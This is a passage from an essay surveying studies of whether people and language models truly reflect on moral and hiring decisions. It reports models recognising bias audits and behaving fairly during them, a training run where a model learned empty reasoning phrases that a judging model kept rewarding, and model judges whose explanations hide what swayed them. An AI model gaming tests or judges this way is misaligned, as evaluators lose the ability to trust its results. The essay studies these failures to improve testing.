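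*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between people and models about which arguments change minds. Models gave more weight than people did to relevance to the topic and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional appeal. Neither set of preferences guarantees good judgement, so we can't simply use human reactions as a standard. For example, people are sometimes right to change their minds because of a new consideration, but often wrong to do so because of a moving story.

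### Values without an answer key

A reference note can settle who composed a violin concerto, but not whether someone should break a promise to protect a friend. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) used 78 such dilemmas to study how eight models revise moral judgements. Each model placed its view on a seven-point scale between two options, then read an argument for a different point on the scale.

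Models moved readily towards nearby positions and much less towards distant ones. They closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the argument was for a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended position in 157 trials at four or more points.

To check whether the distant arguments were just worse, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, without telling it the distance. Allowing for these ratings changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. The models therefore seem to discount a moral argument because its conclusion is far from their own view. This can be sensible, as it was for the reader who doubted the study by ice cream manufacturers. But a model that rejected every distant conclusion, however good the argument, would be as hard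 to correct as the manager who has an explanation ready for any record.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tests whether a model's moral judgements are consistent. Three small models answered differently worded questions about the same scenario while following a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The researchers translated the answers into logical statements and checked them for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

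These contradictions suggest that the models had no settled principle to revise. But the questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, which may justify some of the differences in the answers. A model can also be consistent without being responsive, since one that always answered "no" would never contradict itself.

Drawing on several ethical theories can even help models reach the accepted moral judgement. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that models switched between theories at more than half of their reasoning steps. In a separate test, models reasoning in steps matched the accepted judgement 60.8% of the time when they could use any theory, but 53.4% when limited to one. The models that switched most were also 1.29 times as easy to talk out of their answers, though this does not show whether the arguments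 justified changing them.

People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral cases to people and to seven models. The three best models agreed with the majority of people on 88% to 89% of the cases. For everyday cases of wrongdoing, people and models also chose which principles made the act wrong, such as harm or broken trust. The overlap between people's and models' choices was only 0.35, where 1 means identical.

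Machidon and colleagues rightly conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral grounds. But the overlap in grounds between one person and another was only 0.42, and models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other. The overlap among the three best models was much higher, at 0.69. These figures cover only stated grounds, which may not be what led to the verdicts.

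### Scoring moral reasoning with rubrics

If experts could judge moral arguments without favouring a conclusion, researchers could sort good arguments from bad even when people disagree about the answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025) offers some evidence that they can. In it, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas should include or avoid. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or explain how two duties conflict. Each has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets, and the score is the weighted sum of the results.

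To test the rubrics, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant. Arguments that experts had written to be weak, medium or strong received significantly different scores. Thirty cases are not many, but researchers could use rubrics like these to choose the good and bad arguments for a test like Ada's.

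The scores do not show that a model is responsive. About 39% of the criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, and a model can list all of these considerations without any of them affecting its answer. Medical schools have the same problem when they grade students' reflections with a rubric.

### Whether a revision carries over

None of these studies shows a model revising a moral view and then applying the revised view to new cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues come closest, because they trained a model on one set of dilemmas and tested it on others. They took 156 conflicts of duty from classic novels and rewarded a small Gemma 4 model for arguments it judged better than its own alternatives. They hoped learning to argue well would also improve the model's judgement.

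The model became more decisive in new cases, but mostly in how firmly it spoke. On difficult dilemmas, the order of the options reversed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But on posts about personal conflicts, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), even when the researchers told the same story from the other side. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

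A direct test could use Daniels's example of rationing treatment by age. Suppose a model first rejects it, then accepts it because everyone passes through both youth and old age. The model should then object less to charging young drivers more for car insurance, since the same argument applies. Its answer about charging more to people with an inherited illness should not change, because most people never have one. If neither answer changes, the model revised only its view of rationing by age. If both change, it is probably just responding to the user's apparent liking for unequal treatment.

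Researchers would have to ask these questions in the same conversation, or give the model a memory. Otherwise it would start the next conversation with its original view, however well it had reflected.

### Endorsement that developers trained

Some developers hope that a model will come to endorse its values on reflection. Anthropic expresses this hope, using the idea of reflective equilibrium, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and so does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right. It expects to revise the document and wants to know where Claude disagrees.

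Brophy objects that such training leaves the principles themselves fixed. Inviting disagreement partly addresses this objection, although the developer still decides what to change.

A model's endorsement of its own values is weak evidence that they are good if it was trained to endorse whatever values it has. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that such a model has good values or subtly bad ones. When asked, the model endorses its values 98% of the time if they are good and 97% of the time if they are bad. An endorsement then raises the probability that its values are good only from 50% to 50.3% (0.98 / 1.95).

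The developer would learn more from a refusal. The probability that the values are bad would rise to 60% (0.03 / 0.05), because the model would be disagreeing despite its training. Even a refusal would be modest evidence, since a model might also refuse because of an odd prompt or random variation in its output.

One reply is that human upbringing raises the same problem. Parents teach children to be honest and praise them for saying that honesty matters. When those children grow up and endorse honesty on reflection, their upbringing is part of the reason. We don't usually dismiss their endorsement on that ground, and if we did, we would have to dismiss nearly all human reflection on values.

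This reply shows that endorsement can be worth something even if training helped cause it. But parents have much less control over the result than developers do. Their children meet people with other values, suffer the consequences of bad decisions, and often reject what they learned at home. A developer can train the answer to "do you endorse your values?" directly, and repeat the training until the model gives the answer the developer wants. Models do learn from writing by people who disagree about almost everything, but later training can teach them which side to take.

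When a person or a model endorses its own values, the endorsement means more if good arguments could still change those values. Developers could train one copy of a model to value honesty and another to value flattery, then give both the same arguments. If each copy defended its own values against every argument, its endorsement would be evidence only of how it was trained. Their endorsements would mean more if good arguments persuaded the second copy to give up flattery and bad arguments failed to persuade the first to give up honesty. But training also shapes what a model accepts as a good reason, so the developers would need arguments whose quality people with quite different values could agree on.

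## Which tests separate the three, and where each fails

One way to test whether a person or model has reflected deeply is to present them with good and bad arguments. The table compares seven tests that deep reflection should pass. A false positive is a case that passes without deep reflection, and a false negative is a case of deep reflection that fails.

| Test, and what counts as passing | What it can separate | Works on | False positive | False negative |
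|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marks in the text:** the writer weighs both sides or doubts herself | None of the three reliably | People and models | A chatbot writes an essay of regret about a patient who never existed | The manager rechecks the work sample and writes only "rejection stands" |
| **Removing the reasons** (Test A): the view weakens when its stated reasons fail | Deep reflection from rationalisation | Both, more cleanly on models | Dana runs out of excuses and hands back the $20 | The manager had another good reason that she did not write down |
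| **Removing or reversing the preference** (Test B): the verdict and the standards stay the same | Rationalisation from the other two | Models, and people in groups | A performer never cared which conclusion she reached | The change also alters real evidence, and a fair judge responds to it |
| **Cutting or altering steps:** the answer changes with them | Deep from performed reflection | Models | A hint bends every step, and the steps do produce the answer | A careful check confirms an answer that earlier steps had settled |
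| **Good and bad arguments:** only the good ones change the view | Deep reflection from the other two | Both | The manager is open to argument but never examined this decision | She has stronger evidence, unknown to the tester, that outweighs a good argument |
| **Grounding of self-reports:** the report changes with the state it describes | Reported reasons from invented ones, and so sometimes deep reflection from rationalisation | Models, and people roughly | A model reports its bias accurately and keeps acting on it | A model finds its bias by comparing old decisions, without access to its own states |
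| **Later conduct:** the conclusion carries over to similar cases | Deep from performed reflection | Both | A student who pretends to have learned to listen always listened well | Someone accepts her conclusion but gives in to an old habit |

Later conduct, perhaps the most natural test, can match a stated view for the wrong reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a study by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust of how closely professors' moral opinions matched their behaviour. The match should be closer for ethicists than for other professors if ethicists discover moral truths and live by them, but also if they are unusually good at inventing principles that permit what they already do. A closer match would therefore not have shown which explanation was right. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all showed similar low-to-moderate correlations.

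### Testing the manager and the screening model

The personnel officer can learn little from the manager's page, but she can rebut one of the reasons on it, for instance by showing that software caused the errors in the work sample. The manager may be rationalising if she immediately raises a different objection, or she may have had two good objections all along.

The officer can't remove the manager's dislike, but she could remove the address and schools that trigger it from the candidate's file and give the file to a colleague. The colleague's opinion would be useful for the hiring decision but only indirect evidence about the manager.

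She could also look at the manager's record. Suppose the manager has rejected 12 of 20 candidates from the region and 15 of 30 from elsewhere. The ten-percentage-point difference could easily be chance, and the candidates may have differed in quality. If the manager invites the next careful applicant from the region, that is some evidence that the manager has changed, though the manager may only have noticed that someone is watching.

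The employer can test the screening model by changing the name on an application and running it again. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports such a test in a Japanese setting, where five models favoured women. Removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of this bias and did not otherwise affect the scores. Telling the models to ignore name and gender did not eliminate it. So when a model appears to accept an instruction to be fair, that is poor evidence that it has become fair.

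Changing only the name on a résumé may be unrealistically minimal, but changing more details makes the result harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. But the versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. For example, they described the women as "understanding" people managers and the men as "technical" leads.

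The researchers then used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four when they acted as senior experts. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, and an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more. So anyone who treated the whole gap as a response to gender would have failed some models partly for responding to the job description.

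A model can also pass because the test is too obvious. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

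Ranking identical applications equally is sensible, so this does not show that the models were hiding a preference. But it also doesn't show how they would rank four different applicants. The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them. The models no longer ranked applicants equally, and without prompting they called only 2% of these requests fairness tests. Their rankings still showed no detectable racial bias. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was about as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

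Karvonen and Marks found gaps, but only when the prompt contained realistic details. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and mostly switched off the models' reasoning, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An employer should therefore test a screening model with the instructions it will actually use.

The employer also needs to change the work sample. If the model rejects the candidate under every name, even when his sample is excellent, it isn't rationalising a dislike of the region, but its paragraph about weighing the sample is performed. If the verdict changes with the sample but not with the name, the model has met one important condition for deep reflection. To learn whether the request to reconsider had any effect, the employer would have to plant a mistake in the model's first assessment and see whether the second one corrects it.

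### No record of the genuine cases

Nobody has a collection of pages known to come from deep reflection, so researchers can't check their tests the way a doctor can check a new blood test against a more reliable diagnosis. Deep reflection, rationalisation and performed reflection can all produce the same page, and neither the writer's word nor the quality of the argument is enough to tell which one did.

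Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others (2026, *Nature*) call a version of this difficulty the "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) discuss the related idea that language models only play characters. They argue that this idea has many versions, and that it is unclear what each predicts and how evidence could tell them apart.

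The working definition of deep reflection avoids part of this dispute. A model playing a careful reasoner meets the definition if it plays the role so thoroughly that new evidence changes its verdict and its later decisions, but not if the role affects only its choice of words. Researchers still have to find out which of these is happening.

Researchers usually label responses using a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they want to know. In the hint experiments, Mirtaheri and Belkin label a response "motivated" if the model would have given a different answer without the hint. This label also covers responses in which the model sensibly trusts an expert. If a fifth of the responses with this label were sensible, a probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would still be wrong about that fifth.

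The choice of proxy can change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint, using the same 10,276 responses. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining responses raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

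The disagreement is much larger than the totals suggest for hints that came from a person, such as a professor. The search and panel together counted 97.3% of these as acknowledged, and Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude did. If a model writes "the professor suggests B" and then argues for B on other grounds, it has mentioned the professor but not written that the suggestion affected its answer.

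The choice of method also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve by one method and seventh by another. A buyer who chose a model by its published score would be relying partly on the researcher's definition of an acknowledgement.

### People who cannot be rerun, and causes that mix

Researchers can restart a model from the same point, but the manager remembers her first decision. If the personnel office gives her the file again next month, she may repeat her answer to seem consistent. Experiments on groups avoid this by giving different people different versions of the file. These experiments can show that a preference affected the group, but not which members.

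It is unclear what the manager would be like without her dislike. She might have noticed other things about past employees, and made friends who would have told her about the region. If the test removes only the dislike, she may still reject the candidate because of a belief that the dislike produced. Removing the memories and beliefs that came from the dislike as well would mean comparing her with someone who has led a different life.

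Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention a related difficulty, which is that most people have met their favourite conclusions before, along with arguments on both sides. Dana, by contrast, had never thought about keeping extra change before she rationalised it. The manager may have accepted a high standard for work samples years ago for good reasons, and may now apply it to this candidate because she dislikes him. The question is how far her dislike distorts her search for reasons now, and her original good reasons can hide that distortion.

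Models are easier to rerun than people, but removing a reason from a model is not simple either. If researchers delete a sentence stating a fact from the model's reasoning, the model may still know that fact from its training. In *Lie to Me*, Young cites a proposal to remove this knowledge too, by making the model unlearn the content of a reasoning step, and then check whether its answer changes.

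The three processes also mix, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that someone who is slightly biased on each of many questions can reach a very different position from someone who is not. Suppose a fair reader of the file would give even odds that the candidate is unsuitable. The manager judges five aspects of it, and each time her dislike multiplies those odds by 1.3. The odds end up at about 3.7 to 1, so she is 79% sure that he is unsuitable. Someone who tested any single judgement would find only a small distortion, which is easy to dismiss.

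For such cases, a yes-or-no result would be less informative than a measure of how much the verdict changes when the evidence changes and how much it changes when the preference does. A manager whose verdict changes a lot with the evidence and a little with the preference has reflected, but not as well as she could have.

### Judges who are biased too

The person judging whether an argument was good, or whether a page shows reflection, may favour one answer. An officer who already thinks the manager is prejudiced may find evasion in every sentence, while one who shares the prejudice may find the same sentences reasonable. Each can give a respectable justification that leaves out the real cause of the judgement.

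Researchers now often use language models as judges because they are fast and cheap, but these models can also give explanations that omit what influenced their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, compared pairs of answers. Researchers had labelled the answers with details such as whether the author was a human or a language model. The labels shifted the verdicts, and answers labelled as human-written did best. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

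Short phrases that suggest reflection can also sway model judges. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested 17 models and found that such phrases lowered accuracy by up to 15% on preference questions and by 2% to 9% on factual questions. The wrong option always came after the phrase, so part of the effect may depend on that order. Asking the judges to reflect on their verdicts did not reliably help, and on preference questions it sometimes lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 8%.

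Fluent reasoning misleads weak judges more than strong ones. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge a set of answers of which 23% were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when given the answers alone and 88% when also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% without the reasoning and 19% with it, rejecting more wrong answers but also more right ones. Reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, led all the judges to accept more answers.

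The newest results suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than its form. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation. Plausible explanations lowered that rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Text that looked like an explanation but had no specific content made the judges slightly stricter.

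That last result differs from what Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because Cai and colleagues used newer judges and showed them one answer at a time. Explanations also made the judges accept more right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The judges became more lenient, but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

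A judge's expectations can also influence its verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a note that stated a finding swayed model judges far more than a note that only asked them to check for it. The effect was largest when the note seemed to come from an expert. On four of five sets of tasks, a note claiming that the work had failed turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than a note claiming that it had succeeded. A judge who is told that the manager is prejudiced, rather than asked to check for prejudice, is likely to make the same sort of mistake.

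Letting judges reason before they decide helps with some of these problems. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges which reason first are better at ignoring features such as the length of an answer. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models are easier to fool with text that resembles reasoning, which is compatible with this result. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes one way that reasoning first can fail. When o4-mini missed an altered step in an argument, it tended to affirm in its reasoning that the step followed instead of checking it.

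The manager can't reliably replace outside judges by examining her own reflection. If she can rationalise her verdict on the candidate, she can also rationalise her verdict on how fairly she reached it. She would need a third verdict to check the second, and so on. De la Croix and Veen add that a report on one's reflection is a new act of reflection, with an audience, and not a measurement of the original.

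*The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that this problem is severe in models because they can only reread and rephrase their own text, which cannot improve what they know without outside input. This is too strong. Models sometimes correct arithmetic by checking it without new information, because checking a step can be easier than producing it. Many models can also get outside input by searching for documents and running programs.

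The paper is right that outside input stops the regress. The manager does not need to vouch for her own fairness if she can compare her opinion of the sample with that of someone who never saw the name. This comparison can also be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the faculty she is trying to check.

### What happens when people prepare for the test

Suppose an examiner has 1,000 pages and thinks that 300 of them came from deep reflection. One test looks for reflective text, which appears in 90% of the deep cases and 80% of the others. A better test reverses the writer's preference and checks whether the verdict stays the same, as it does in 80% of the deep cases and 20% of the others. Training then raises the rate among the others from 20% to 70%. The last column gives the chance that a page that passes came from deep reflection.

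| Test | Deep cases that pass | Other cases that pass | Chance of deep reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective text | 270 of 300 | 560 of 700 | 0.33 |
| Preference reversal | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 0.63 |
| Preference reversal, after training for it | 240 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 0.33 |

After the training, the better test identifies deep reflection no better than a quick read of the text. Deep cases pass as often as before, but most of the other cases now pass too.

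The 20% figure also depends on most of the other cases being rationalisations. Someone who only performs reflection may have no preference to reverse. If half of the other cases were performances and 90% of those passed, 55% of the other cases would pass, and the chance of deep reflection would rise only to 0.38, even without any training.

Training a model to pass a test can still do some good. A screening model is fairer if changing only the name doesn't change its verdict, whether or not it reflects. But if it has learned to recognise the test, it may be fair only during testing.

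Rewarding a model for the outward signs of reflection is riskier still. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model ended up writing phrases that introduce reasoning, with no reasoning after them, and the judging model kept rewarding it.

Developers have tried to design rewards that are harder to satisfy without real checking. The most basic of the five principles in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) is that a reflection must judge the previous step correctly, without inventing errors or approving real ones. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a reflective word such as "wait" only if the step that contains it makes the reference answer more likely. These rewards need a known answer or a reliable judge. Under OPERA's reward, a model could also learn to put "wait" in front of steps that would have helped anyway.

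Even measuring how much reflection improves a model's answers can mislead if developers select models for that improvement. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) points out that a model has more to gain from reflection if more of its first answers are wrong.

Suppose two models each correct half of their wrong first answers and change 5% of their right ones to wrong. One starts with 80% right and gains 6 points, reaching 86%. The other starts with 60% right and gains 17 points, reaching 77%. A developer who picked the model with the larger gain would get worse first answers and worse final answers.

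Schools could reduce the pressure to perform reflection by leaving some goals of reflective teaching unassessed, or by judging students on their progress since their earlier work, as De la Croix and Veen suggest. Judging progress still gives students a reason to write something weak in the first year. Developers can similarly keep some tests out of training, but a test loses part of its value if they keep retraining until a model passes it.

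### Using several tests

If every test fails on some pages, an examiner can combine several that fail on different ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages come from deep reflection, and two tests each pass 80% of those and 20% of the rest, with unrelated mistakes. Then 192 of the deep pages and 28 of the others pass both tests. A page that passes both has a 0.87 chance of coming from deep reflection, compared with 0.63 for a page that passes when only one test is used. If both tests make mistakes on the same pages, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.63.

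The tests should therefore be combined so that each catches what another misses. A performer may pass when the examiner reverses a supposed preference, because she never had that preference, but she is likely to fail when the examiner changes the work sample. A rationaliser whose biased steps do lead to her conclusion may pass when researchers alter those steps, but not when they remove the bias. Haas and colleagues similarly recommend a set of tests, some to expose imitation and others to confirm competence.

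A model that recognises tests could pass all of them for that reason, so the tests also need to differ from one another and not look like tests. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats and a planted control, in which researchers add a bias of known size to check that their method finds it. When they added a bias of 0.50 places to a set of rankings, they recovered 0.48. When they added 0.10 places, they recovered 0.08, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out zero, so their method could miss a small bias.

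Strict combinations of tests, however, reject many good cases. In the example, 108 of the 300 deep cases fail at least one test. An examiner might accept this when deciding whether a model may screen applicants without supervision, but not when deciding whether to fail a student. The tests are also proxies, and agreement between them would be more convincing if researchers had some cases for which they knew the correct classification.

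### Measuring reliability alone

The other response is to measure only how good the decisions are, without asking whether the reflection is genuine. An employer wants to hire people who will do the job well and to treat applicants fairly. On this view, if the screening model achieves both, it doesn't matter whether its reflection was genuine.

The best argument for this response is that reliability can be measured. The employer can compare decisions with later job performance, give the model the same file twice, and count how often it corrects a planted mistake. None of this requires a theory of what happens inside the model or the manager. Measuring reliability also removes the reward for sounding thoughtful, because second thoughts count only if they improve the decisions. And it applies the same standard to the manager and the model, which is hard to do with tests that work on only one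 of them.

The main problem is that a model that was reliable on past cases may not be reliable on new ones. Suppose most applicants from one region in last year's files happened to submit careless work samples. A model that looks for errors and a model that rejects people from the region would make nearly the same decisions, and both might look 95% reliable. If the firm then opens an office in the region and receives hundreds of careful applications, the first model will still do well and the second will reject most of them. The firm could have foreseen this before any bad results if it had known the second model's reasons.

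This is why some researchers want to keep asking how models reach their decisions. In a paper quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, Haas and colleagues argue that proof of moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Nobody can test a model on every situation it will meet, so we also need some knowledge of why it succeeds. Moral questions also often have no agreed answer to check a decision against, and the firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job.

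In practice the two responses overlap. To find out in advance whether the model will fail in the new region, the firm has to vary the region and the quality of the sample separately, and the same experiments help separate rationalisation from reflection. With a screening model, the firm can run these experiments without deciding whether to call the result deep reflection. It cannot do this with the manager, who makes too few decisions for anyone to measure her reliability well, so the personnel office has more reason to care how she reached her last one.
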